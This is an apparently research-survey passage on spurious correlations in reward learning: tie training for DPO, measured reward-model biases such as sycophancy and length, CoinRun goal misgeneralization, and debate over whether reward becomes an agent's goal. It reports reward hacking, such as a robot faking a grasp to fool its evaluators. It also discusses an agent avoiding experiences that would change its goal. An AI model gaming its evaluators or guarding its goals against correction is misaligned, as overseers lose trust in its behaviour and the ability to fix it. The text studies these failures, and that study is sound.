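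Both causes appear in Moya and colleagues' experiments. In their main linear construction, the simulated judges responded to the full feature difference, including the spurious part. In a variant where the judges used only the relevant features, the spurious weight overshot its predicted value and then drifted down, as the end's weight did in the coin game. It was still too high after 15,000 steps, so stopping early can also leave a spurious weight.

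The neural-network test depends on how noisy the features are. A hidden quality score determines the preferences, and the network receives a scrambled mixture of ten relevant features, ten spurious ones and one shortcut. Each relevant feature is the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.0. The shortcut is 6.0 times the quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of only 0.15. Even an average of all ten relevant features would have noise of about 0.32 if their errors were independent, so the shortcut is by far the best guide to quality in the training data.

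### What more data does not remove

Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into two parts. Let θ̂ be the weights learned from n pairs, θ_train the weights that unlimited data from the same source would give, and θ_Q the best weights for the conditions the model meets in use. With J as the average log-probability of the right choice under those conditions,

J(θ_Q) − J(θ̂) = [J(θ_Q) − J(θ_train)] + [J(θ_train) − J(θ̂)]

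The second bracket is estimation error, which comes from having a finite sample. Apart from a small contribution from regularization, the bound on this error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, whereas the first bracket doesn't contain n.

In the top row of the table, the average score gap between preferred and rejected responses is 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.27 × 0.5, or 0.41 in units of 2/β. If the spurious feature reverses its sign in use, the gap falls to 0.15. A learner restricted to the relevant feature would have a gap of 0.36 in both cases. Training on a million more pairs would give a more precise estimate of the spurious weight of 0.27 but would not reduce it.

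The neural network behaved this way when Moya and colleagues trained it on 2,000 to 128,000 pairs and tested it on pairs with the spurious correlations reversed. Its accuracy levelled off near 25%, so it picked the worse response about three times in four, and 64 times as much data did not change that. A learner that ignored the spurious features would have stayed above 50%. The theory predicts this result when the shortcut is much cleaner than the relevant features, as it was here. The result does not show that a network will keep relying on every correlated feature however much data it gets.

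A linear version of the test is harder to interpret. As the number of pairs grew from 200 to 50,000, accuracy under a reversed correlation levelled off just below chance. If the labels depended only on the relevant features, as in the listed settings, logistic regression should have reduced the weight on the spurious features to near zero. Most likely, the spurious features followed the preferences, as described in the summary of the experiments, and so carried information that the relevant features did not.

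If the spurious feature adds no information, more data does help, but the amount needed depends on the correlation. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that strong correlations require large amounts of data, and that perfectly correlated features, like those in the original coin levels, cannot be separated with any amount. In the two-feature model, the variance of each estimated weight is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). For the same precision, a correlation of 0.9 requires about 5 times as many pairs as no correlation, and a correlation of 0.99 requires about 50 times as many.

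Moya and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 invented choices between two hotels. Attributes including price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. Building age, lobby size and the number of employees correlated with quality in training but did not affect it. The model chose correctly 92% of the time on similar pairs, 74% when the irrelevant attributes no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed. Because the training correlation was set at 0.99, some of this loss in accuracy might disappear with more pairs, but they tested only one data size, so it is unclear how much. Adding pairs of nearly equal hotels to the training data reduced the loss, a remedy that belongs under "Training data that separates the relevant feature from its companions".

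### Features that are easier to learn

The data alone determine which solutions the learner can settle on. When several solutions fit equally well, the one it reaches also depends on how easily the network can pick up each feature, because this affects the path learning takes.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks trained by gradient descent to rely on simple features even when more complex ones predict as well or better. One cause is gradient starvation, in which learning one feature quickly removes the errors that would have led the network to learn the others.

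Suppose a logistic regression model learns from pairs of responses in which the relevant feature differs by 1 and the spurious feature by 3, always in favour of the preferred response. The weights start at zero and β is 1. Each update changes the spurious weight three times as much as the relevant one, and that weight multiplies a difference three times as large, so the spurious feature supplies nine tenths of the score. When the score reaches 5, the spurious feature contributes 4.5 and the relevant one 0.5. The factor 1 − σ, which scales each update, has by then fallen from 0.5 to 0.0067, so updates are about 75 times smaller than at the start. If the spurious feature now reverses, the score is −4, and the model gives the better response a probability of under 2%, even though the relevant feature has predicted the preference perfectly throughout.

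Inside a network, a feature that the network already represents clearly is the equivalent of a large difference. Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this in reinforcement learning, reported in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They trained GPT-2, a small language model by present standards, to continue film reviews. The reward favoured positive text if the prompt had a certain target feature and negative text if it didn't. Each task also had a spurious feature. In one task, the target was a high rating at the start of the prompt, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating.

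They measured how extractable a feature was by training a classifier to detect it from the model's representations and counting the bits needed to transmit the correct labels with the classifier's help. Fewer bits mean a more extractable feature. They then varied the share of training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. These counterexamples could teach the model to ignore the spurious feature.

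| Target feature | Spurious feature | Bits for spurious ÷ bits for target | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces near the start | Leading dash | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" rather than "movie" | Opening "A" | 0.65 | 1% |
| Leading dash | Even number of spaces near the start | 5.64 | None |

The last column gives the share of training prompts that were counterexamples, meaning they contradicted the spurious feature, when the model earned high reward on prompts with only that feature. When the target was much easier to extract, the model used it without any counterexamples. When the target was a count of spaces, half the training prompts had to be counterexamples. Even then, Cruz and colleagues could not conclude that the model had learned the target. For most tasks, reward on prompts with only the target stayed low, and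 in the space-counting task the model may have learned to write negative text every time.

The experiments had one spurious feature per task, and Cruz and colleagues discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature. Still, the results indicate that a bias known from supervised fine-tuning also occurs when the only feedback is a reward. They also suggest that, all else equal, an agent in the original coin levels will learn the rule whose feature is easier to extract from the screen.

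### Cue competition in animals

Psychologists found the same problem in conditioning experiments. In blocking, an animal first learns that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter then presents the tone and a light together before the food. The animal learns little about the light, even though food follows it every time. In overshadowing, the tone and the light appear together from the start, and the more noticeable cue gains most of the associative strength.

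The Rescorla–Wagner model, from 1972, explains both with one rule. Each cue i has an associative strength V_i, and after a trial every cue that was present changes by

ΔV_i = a_i(λ − total V of the cues present)

where a_i is the cue's learning rate and λ is the strength that the outcome can support, here 1. All the cues share one prediction error. Suppose the tone is more noticeable, with a rate of 0.4 against 0.1 for the light.

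| Trial | Overshadowing: tone | Overshadowing: light | Blocking: tone | Blocking: light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 | absent |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.64 | absent |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.78 | absent |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.87 | absent |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

After four trials with both cues, the light has a strength of 0.19 without earlier training on the tone and 0.02 with it. On the fifth trial of the blocking sequence, the error is only 0.13, which leaves little to learn from. Overshadowing is a small-scale form of gradient starvation. The cue that is learned faster uses up the shared error, and the split of 0.80 to 0.20 reflects the two learning rates.

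This kind of competition protects a learner that already relies on the relevant feature, because a new feature that adds no information gains almost no weight. It is just as effective at keeping a learner that relies on a spurious feature from learning the relevant one. For example, a language model that already responds to confident phrasing when reward training begins may learn little about accuracy as long as confident answers keep earning reward.

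Blocking can last because the two cues are perfectly correlated once the light appears, so any pair of weights that adds up to 1 leaves no error. In the two-feature model, if the correlation is below 1, the weights settle at a single point, and the order of training affects only how long they take to reach it. One trial with the light alone and no food would likewise produce an error due only to the light.

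### When the learner collects its own data

A fixed set of preference pairs contains whatever correlations its collectors left in it. A reinforcement learner produces part of its own data because its actions affect what happens next. Random variation in those actions breaks some correlations without help from the designers.

Suppose an agent earns reward by pulling a lever and also habitually rings a bell. If it sometimes pulls the lever without ringing the bell, it still gets the reward, and the bell's credit starts to cancel out. The same kind of variation kept the thousand yes/no decisions independent.

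The amount of variation in the agent's behavior limits how fast training can remove a pointless habit. If the agent pulls the lever and rings the bell with a probability of 99% each, it pulls the lever without ringing the bell in only about 10 episodes out of 1,000. Training tends to reduce the variation further, so the habit can survive because the agent rarely skips it.

Exploration cannot break a correlation that the agent has no control over. In the original coin levels, the agent can jump, wait or run back to the start, but the coin is always at the end of the level, so no policy can produce an episode in which it is somewhere else.

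A language model can vary the length, tone and expressed confidence of its answers, so if the reward came from an accurate judge, exploration would reveal that these features don't matter. In RLHF, the reward comes from a reward model that may already give weight to them. If it gives weight to length, longer answers do score higher, so length is relevant to the score and spurious only as a guide to what people wanted. More exploration then helps the language model learn to exploit the effect of length on the score.

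Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe a further complication. They measure how much a reward model relies on each feature by fitting its score as a weighted sum of features:

g = (average of ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹ × (average of Φ × score)

where Φ is the list of features of a response. The formula has the same form as the solution of Σθ = (2/β)μ, and like that solution it depends on the data behind the averages. A reward model can show no reliance on length across a fixed test set and still rely on it across the responses that a language model writes after training on its scores.

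Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a leading reward model, with a penalty for every token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped, but its score on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. The model controlled both the length and the confidence of its responses, so when greater length no longer increased the reward, training shifted it towards greater confidence.

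### Biases in current reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measures the size of these biases in five reward models: three from the Skywork family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. Skywork-Llama-8B led a standard ranking of reward models at the time.

To test the effect of length, Fein and colleagues measured how often each reward model scored a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above a wrong one. They then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions from an average of 171 words to 477 without changing the answers. To test for sycophancy, they kept only questions that the reward model answered correctly by itself, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the reward model favored the suggested answer. They also put "I'm not entirely sure, but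 I think" in front of correct answers.

| Reward model | Prefers correct solution, concise | Prefers correct solution, verbose | Sides with user's wrong answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 63% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 43% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 58% | 22.6 points |
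| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 31% | 27.1 points |

The older model has the familiar bias towards long responses. It could not distinguish right from wrong solutions of similar length, yet it picked the right one 84% of the time when the right one was longer. The four newer models have the opposite bias and are more likely to choose a wrong solution when the right one is wordy. Fein and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long responses. The two-feature model allows for such a reversal because the spurious weight becomes negative when μs drops below 0.3.

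On RewardBench 2, a benchmark of varied prompts, the same four models instead tend to give longer responses higher scores. The rank correlations between length and score range from 0.27 to 0.47, compared with 0.61 for the DeBERTa model. This may be because longer responses are better on that benchmark. But whether a reward model counts as biased for or against length depends on the responses used to measure it, as the formula for g implies.

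Sycophancy has decreased but persists. It is harder to isolate than length because users are often right, so agreement with the user is partly a sign of a correct answer. When Fein and colleagues tried to remove the reward models' response to agreement, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing other problems.

They also tested whether reward models are biased towards the writing style of particular language models. For each response, they measured how much more probable it was under one language model than under nine others, and correlated that with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models, or 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses. The newest reward models were no less biased than the oldest.

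## Training data that separates the relevant feature from its companions

When two features agree in every training case, reward cannot determine how much weight each should get. Designers can remove the ambiguity by adding cases in which the features disagree, so that following the spurious one reduces reward. They can instead add cases in which only the spurious feature varies, so that the learner can discover that it does not affect reward.

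The two-weight policy for the coin game shows how the two remedies differ. The ordinary levels only require w₁ + w₂ to be positive. A level with the coin on the left and the end on the right also requires w₂ − w₁ to be negative. Together, these conditions make the coin's weight, w₁, larger than the absolute value of w₂. The policy then favors the correct move in every level, but w₂ may still be well above zero. If the learner instead has to respond identically to two levels that differ only in where they end, w₁ + w₂ must equal w₁ − w₂, so w₂ must be zero.

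### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated CoinRun levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin next to the wall at the right end. When the coin was at a random reachable spot instead, the agents generally ran past it but still dodged enemies and obstacles.

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin is often in its path. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.1% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

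The trained agents had a critic as well as a policy. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's forecasts were much higher near the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues replaced the end wall with one that the agent could pass through, the critic's forecast typically peaked just before the wall, but the agent ran through it in all 114 episodes in which it got there.

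The failure became much rarer when 2% of the training levels had the coin in a random place, and more such levels helped further. So few are probably enough partly because an agent that has mastered the ordinary levels gets the reward its critic expects there, so those levels produce advantages close to zero. Most of the remaining learning signal comes from the levels where it misses the coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level, so the coin doesn't have to move far during training. Agents relied on location more persistently in a maze game that Langosco and colleagues tested. They placed a piece of cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. When the region is small, going to the corner brings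 the agent close to the cheese anyway, so the habit reduces its reward only slightly.

Moving an object during training separates only the features that the environment's designers thought of. In another maze, the goal was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so the agents could not rely on location. Langosco and colleagues then gave the agents a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. Color and shape had always gone together in training, so following either one earned the same reward.

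### Letting regret choose the levels

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, propose a way to find informative levels without knowing which feature is spurious. A policy's regret in a level is the highest expected return possible there minus the policy's own expected return. An adversary, a second program, searches for levels with high regret, and the agent trains on them. If the agent always goes to the corner, its regret is high in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps supplying such levels until the agent changes its behavior.

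They prove that ordinary training lacks this protection when informative levels are rare. Suppose that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that the features disagree in 1% of levels. A policy that fails in all of those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may produce it. If an adversary picks the levels, the same policy can lose as much as 1. If training instead brings worst-case regret to within 0.01 of its minimum, the policy will be within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mix of those levels.

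The theorem about ordinary training shows only that it can fail, and the CoinRun result with 2% random coins suggests that this failure is often avoidable. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' grid-world experiments, agents trained on randomly drawn levels did learn the wrong goal. Regret-based training made this less common but did not eliminate it.

The method also has two requirements that may be hard to meet outside a game. The adversary must be able to generate levels in which the features disagree, and the reward must be correct in those levels, even though a reward function is most likely to be wrong in unusual situations.

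### When more information makes imitation worse

The same confusion arises when a program learns by copying an expert, without any reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking from the light, but on the road it will then brake only if the light is already on. Hiding the dashboard forces the network to learn to brake for pedestrians.

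They also reproduce results by Wang and colleagues from driving in the video game GTA V, where one network received the car's recent path as input and another did not. The network given the path predicted the expert's recorded actions better (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But when driving, it covered about half the distance, 145 against 269, and had almost twice as many collisions.

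De Haan and colleagues find out which inputs matter by letting the learner act. They train one network on the expert's recordings, hiding a random subset of the inputs each time so that the network can work with whichever inputs remain. They then run it with different subsets, record the total reward of each run, and fit a regression that estimates how much each input adds to the reward. Later runs favor subsets with high predicted reward. With 30 inputs there are about a billion subsets, but the regression has only about 30 numbers to estimate.

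The learner makes its own mistakes in these runs, so they contain information that the recordings lack. An expert's previous action is a good guide to the next one, since the expert was usually doing the right thing. A learner that copies its previous action after a mistake will repeat the mistake and lose reward.

De Haan and colleagues tested the remedy on two simple control tasks and three Atari games, but not on driving. They added the previous action to the inputs of each. In the control tasks, a few dozen runs recovered most of the lost performance, and the search found the correct inputs. In the Atari games, the remedy improved all three scores and in two games matched a network that never saw the previous action. The remedy works best when each input stands for a single thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the inputs of one control task, the score after 30 runs fell from −137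 to −145.

Later methods need less access to the environment or use other sources of information. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the previous action is the spurious input, which allows training on recordings alone. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) varies how episodes start to find which inputs to hide. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to direct the network to the relevant parts of the image.

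### Ties between equally good answers

The same text carries an answer's quality, length and tone, so developers can't simply hide the spurious features from a language model. Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs of answers that are equally good but differ in spurious features. For each pair, developers pick the "preferred" answer at random, or include the pair twice with opposite labels. They mix these ties with the ordinary pairs and run DPO as usual.

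Let m be the gap between the model's scores for the two answers, which is βθ·d in the notation for DPO. Averaged over both labels, the loss for a tie is

−½[log σ(m) + log σ(−m)]

When the labels favor the longer and shorter answers equally often, the expected loss is lowest at a score gap m of 0. Suppose the model scores the longer answer 2 points higher. If the label favors the longer answer, the update widens the gap with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or 0.12, because the model already gave that label a probability of 0.88. If the label favors the shorter answer, the update narrows the gap with a strength of 0.88. On average, the updates narrow the gap with a strength of 0.38, which shrinks as the gap closes.

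The two answers don't differ in the relevant features, so the weights on those features get no gradient from ties. The ordinary pairs still train them. In the two-feature model, ties therefore change only the second of the two equations for the resting point:

θc + ρθs = (2/β)μc

ρθc + (1 + k)θs = (2/β)μs, where k = ts/(1 − t)

Here t is the share of ties in the training data, and s is the average squared difference in the spurious feature within a tie. The table uses the earlier case (μc = 0.6, μs = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5) with s = 5. All results are in units of 2/β, and the last two columns give the average score gap between better and worse answers.

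| Share of ties | Relevant weight | Spurious weight | Gap with training correlation | Gap with spurious feature reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 30% | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 50% | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The relevant weight rises because less of the credit goes to the spurious feature. Ties are much less effective if the two answers hardly differ. For example, with s at 1 instead of 5, a 30% share of ties leaves a spurious weight of 0.17.

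Moya and colleagues prove that ties shrink spurious weights in general, using the same small-score approximation as before and one further technical condition. In their neural-network test, training with 25% ties raised accuracy from about 25% to about 70% when correlations were reversed. The ties made little visible difference when the training set was small, because estimation error was then the larger problem.

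### The hotel test

For the test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Moya and colleagues added about 2,100 ties, or pairs of hotels of nearly equal quality, to the 5,000 choices between hotels, so that ties made up 30% of the data. In "informative" ties, one hotel, chosen at random, had the best value of every irrelevant attribute and the other had the worst. In "non-informative" ties, the irrelevant attributes varied with quality, so they were also similar for the two hotels.

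| Training data | Accuracy, training correlation | Accuracy, no correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With non-informative ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With informative ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

Both kinds of tie add the same amount of data, so the 10-point difference under reversed correlation must come from the contrast within the ties. In a separate comparison over five random seeds, even a 10% share of informative ties raised accuracy under reversed correlation from 64.1% to 75.5%, and a 50% share raised it to 86.4%.

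The model with informative ties still made some use of the irrelevant attributes. Its accuracy was lowest when there was no correlation, whereas a model that ignored those attributes would be about equally accurate in all three conditions. This may be because all the irrelevant attributes were at their best or worst together within each tie, so the loss penalized only their combined effect. A positive weight on lobby size could cancel a negative weight on the number of employees in every tie, but the two weights could still cause errors when the attributes varied separately.

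### Choosing which ties to use

Some ties change a model much more than others. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues first train a model on ordinary pairs and use it to rank a pool of candidate ties. They then train a new model from scratch on the ordinary pairs and the highest-ranked ties.

They measure spurious reliance as the average of (θs·ds)² over ordinary pairs, which is the squared contribution of the spurious features to the score gap before scaling by β. The influence of a tie is the rate at which this average falls when the tie enters training with a very small weight. It is proportional to

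tanh(m/2) × a

The first factor is the strength of the push, which is 0 when the model scores both answers equally and approaches 1 in absolute value as the gap between the scores grows. The second factor, a, measures whether the push reduces reliance once the ordinary pairs have readjusted the other weights. The two factors can have opposite signs, and the tie then increases reliance.

As long as the weights on the ties are small, the influence of a set of ties is the sum of their individual influences, so the best 100 ties are the 100 with the largest influence. In a linear model, the predicted effects of single ties differed from the actual effects by about 4% overall and had the right sign for 99.8% of ties.

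Influence takes a lot of computation in a large network because it requires a gradient for every tie and an estimate of the loss's curvature. The gap m only requires running the model and its starting version on both answers. A large gap between two equally good answers is a sign that the model relies on something spurious. If the differences within ties follow a suitable normal distribution, a large gap also predicts that the push will go in a useful direction. The expected influence is then proportional to m tanh(m/2), so a tie with a gap of 2 has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a gap of 0.2.

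Ranking by gap alone did about as well as ranking by influence in most tests, and slightly better in one. The table compares the accuracy of ranking by gap alone with that of choosing ties at random when the correlations are reversed.

| Test | Ties with the largest gaps | Random ties that they matched or beat |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | 1,500 |
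| Llama-3.2-1B, hotels | 300 | 750 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, emojis | 500 | 750 |
| Qwen3-4B, hotels (one run) | 500 | 1,000 |

The emoji task used real pairs of safe and unsafe answers, with the safe answer always preferred. In training, the safe answer usually contained more blue diamond emojis, and each tie paired a safe answer with a copy that had none. With 500 ties, choosing them by gap gave 68.4% accuracy under reversed correlation, compared with 59.3% for choosing them at random. On the hotel task, the figures were 92.1% and 74.6%. These aren't comparable with the earlier results because this version of the hotel task was new and harder, and a model without ties scored only 30.5% on it.

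High accuracy under reversed correlation can be misleading, because a model that penalizes emojis would also score well. Moya, Matlia and colleagues therefore also tested the models without any correlation, where a preference for or against the spurious feature only adds errors. With the 500 chosen ties, accuracy was 92.9% on hotels and 81.3% on emojis, compared with 85.7% and 77.5% with random ties. This is good evidence that the ties mostly removed the shortcut. In the emoji task, removing it also lowered accuracy under the training correlation, from 96.1% to 92.6% when all 2,000 ties were used.

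The order of training also mattered. With all 2,000 ties, new models reached 95.3% on reversed hotels, but models trained on the ordinary pairs and then on the ties reached only 80.2%. With 100 ties, the models trained in two stages did better, reaching 67.3% against 55.9% for new models. In both tasks, however, the two-stage models still gave very different scores to equally good answers.

### Other ways to change preference data

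Tie training has several alternatives, and they differ in whether someone has to name the spurious feature first.

| Method | Data that it adds or emphasizes | Must someone name the feature? |
|---|---|---|
| Ties from annotators | Answers that a judge considers equally good | No |
| Counterfactual augmentation by editing | An answer and a copy with one attribute changed | Yes |
| Answers to other prompts | Two irrelevant answers, labelled as a tie | No |
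| Opposed pairs | Pairs in which the better answer has less of the spurious feature | Yes |
| Reweighting | Existing pairs in which the features disagree | Usually |

Counterfactual augmentation creates examples that show what would happen if one feature were different. Kim, Oh and Lee used it in 2025 against length bias. All the ties in *Selective Tie Learning* also come from edits to a known spurious attribute, so its experiments don't show that the method works when the attribute is unknown.

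RRM, a method by Liu and colleagues, avoids this requirement by taking two answers to other prompts and labelling them as a tie for the current prompt. As Moya, Matlia and colleagues point out, such answers generally differ in relevant features too, so these ties also affect the relevant weights, and the theory of tie training does not cover them.

Opposed pairs push the spurious weight down more strongly than ties do. If the spurious feature adds 2 points to the worse answer's score and the answers are otherwise nearly equal, the push has a strength of 0.88, against 0.38 for a tie. When the spurious weight reaches zero, a tie stops pushing, but an opposed pair still pushes with a strength of 0.5. Too many opposed pairs can therefore make a model penalize the feature. A similar overcorrection may explain why some recent reward models score short solutions higher.

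Reweighting needs no new answers, but some of the existing pairs must contradict the spurious feature. The original coin levels contain no such examples, so reweighting would not help there. Suppose the longer answer wins in 900 of 1,000 pairs. Giving each of the other 100 pairs nine times the weight removes the correlation, but the estimates become about as precise as those from 360 equally weighted pairs. Developers can reweight without identifying the feature by giving more weight to the pairs that a first model gets wrong, but this also gives more weight to pairs that people mislabelled.

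Developers can also keep an answer but reinforce it under a different prompt, as "Does reward reinforce the reasoning behind an action?" describes.

### Who decides that two answers are equal?

Tie training requires pairs of equally good answers, so no one has to identify the spurious features. An annotator can mark two answers as about equal, or a language model can rewrite an answer in a different style and a judge can check that the quality is the same. The two answers don't have to be exactly equal. In a linear test by Moya and colleagues, tie training still worked when the relevant features varied slightly within each pair, with a variance of 0.1 compared with 5 for the spurious features.

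A judge who is fooled by appearances is a more serious problem, because the errors are systematic. Suppose a judge's impression of an answer is its quality plus half its polish. If two answers make the same impression and one has an extra unit of polish, that one must be half a unit lower in quality. The loss on this false tie is lowest when the model also scores the answers equally, so training on such ties teaches the model to share the judge's bias and weight polish half as much as quality.

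Tied pairs can still help if the judge who declares the ties is more careful than the people who labelled the ordinary pairs. If the careful judge gives polish a tenth of the weight of quality and the ordinary labellers give it half, training on the ties pulls the model's weight on polish down towards a tenth. Asking the same judge to choose the better of two nearly equal answers would be riskier, since polish is most likely to decide the choice when the difference in quality is small.

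False ties may also undermine selecting ties by the gap between the model's scores. If a judge wrongly calls two answers equal, a model that detects the difference in quality will score them far apart, and the selection rule will favor that tie. This problem could not arise in the hotel experiments because the edits left quality exactly unchanged. Selection also saves little annotation, because the whole pool of ties has to exist before the model can rank it.

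The language models in these tests have 1 to 4 billion parameters, and the experimenters created the spurious correlations themselves. Neither study tested ties against sycophancy or length bias in natural preference data, where one change to an answer often affects both its style and its substance. The theory also covers only preference training. Ties have no direct equivalent in GRPO, where a group of answers with equal rewards provides no learning signal.

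## Does reward reinforce the reasoning behind an action?

An agent can take the right action for the wrong reason. If reward strengthens the reason along with the action, two agents that took the same actions in training for different reasons may behave differently later, even if every reward was correct.

### Reward as an update rather than a goal

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward in policy-gradient training is only a number in the update. In Turner's account, it strengthens the computations that led to it, and most of those may have nothing to do with reward. Turner argued that people misread this role. Textbooks describe an agent that learns to maximize reward, which suggests that reward becomes the agent's goal.

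Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press updates the robot's network while it is processing trash and cans, which strengthens rules such as "if there is trash ahead, pick it up". The robot may later discover that the button causes the updates and that it could press the button itself. But its training hasn't strengthened any tendency to seek updates, so Turner sees no reason to expect it to press the button.

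In response to the objection that training selects policies for high reward, Turner applies the underspecification argument from the coin game to reward itself. If the agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then selecting for reward equally selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. Wanting reward is therefore only one of the motives consistent with the agent's behavior in training.

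This answer works only while the motives agree. One commenter objected that reward would have to match task completion perfectly in practice, which is a very strong condition. If the robot sometimes gets reward for pushing trash under a rug, a policy that pursues reward earns more in those episodes than one that pursues a clean room, just as a policy that follows the coin earns more when the coin is moved. Another commenter replied that reward and task completion may match closely enough in the early episodes for the agent to end up with the goal of a clean room. If it also understands its situation by then, it may avoid experiences that would change that goal.

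Much therefore depends on whether the agent already has a concept of reward when the two motives begin to diverge. In 2022, Turner thought that an agent early in training was no more likely to think about reward than about the color of the walls. By 2025, Turner had accepted that a language model can pick up thoughts about reward in pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text, and that RLHF may well reinforce them.

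### The diamond dispute

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Turner imagines an agent that first learns to predict images and text and to imitate people, some of whom walk towards diamonds. It therefore has a concept of diamonds before it receives any reward. Trainers then reward it for approaching diamonds. Connecting the existing concept to movement is probably a small change to the network, so Turner expects the updates to strengthen a rule like "if a diamond is near, approach it". Turner uses the term "shard" for an influence like this, which affects decisions when certain situations activate it.

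To keep the agent from learning to approach anything shiny, the trainers replace the diamond with other objects and penalize the agent for approaching them. They then move on to harder tasks, such as mazes and chess, that each end near a diamond. Since diamonds are present at every reward and chess at only some, Turner expects the diamond shard to become the strongest. Gradient starvation should then keep rival concepts from replacing it.

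Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied that an agent trained only to walk to diamonds never learns to think. Once the tasks require thinking, reward also promotes internal goals that help with thinking, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Soares also expects the agent to acquire goals close to the intended one, such as collecting glittering things or cut stones, or being near diamonds rather than having them exist. When a more capable agent reflects on its conflicting goals, the goal that was strongest in training may not win, just as a person who greatly enjoys mocking opponents may give it up because of a slight unease.

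Turner's best answer is that the plan allows the agent to have other shards, as long as the diamond shard is strong, and that an agent that understands its own training will try to protect what it currently wants. This deals fairly well with the extra goals but less well with reflection, because a diamond shard that is strong when reflection begins doesn't determine how the agent will settle conflicts between its shards.

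Another commenter thought the plan's main flaw was assuming correct labels. Trainers make systematic mistakes, and the agent could learn their pattern. Suppose the trainers reward the agent for approaching anything that looks like a diamond to them, and they are wrong in 3% of cases. Being a diamond is then the spurious feature. By the arithmetic of the two-weight coin policy, the weight on "diamond" at first grows 94% as fast as the weight on "looks like a diamond to the trainers", and later only the second weight keeps growing.

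Quintin Pope, who developed these ideas with Turner, replied that people don't usually end up pursuing the activity of their own reward circuitry, and that networks often memorize exceptions instead of inferring the hidden process behind them. Turner added that the agent would already have the concept of a diamond but would never have seen the labelling process, and that the trainers would label only about 50 to 1,000 approaches. The commenter answered that the agent would only need to model some simple regularity in the errors, not the whole process. In one early experiment with human feedback, a simulated robot learned to hold its gripper in front of a ball so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

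Both sides could be right in different cases, since Cruz and colleagues found that the share of counterexamples needed depends on how easy each feature is to extract. A small share of wrong labels could therefore redirect the agent if their pattern is easy to detect. If the pattern is subtle and the concept of a diamond is already clear, the agent is more likely to learn about diamonds and treat the errors as noise.

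Leon Lang asked why reward should credit the diamond concept in particular. Lang's formalization treats a policy as a weighted sum of shards:

π(a | o) = exp(Σ αᵢ(o) fᵢ(o, a)) / (the same expression summed over all actions)

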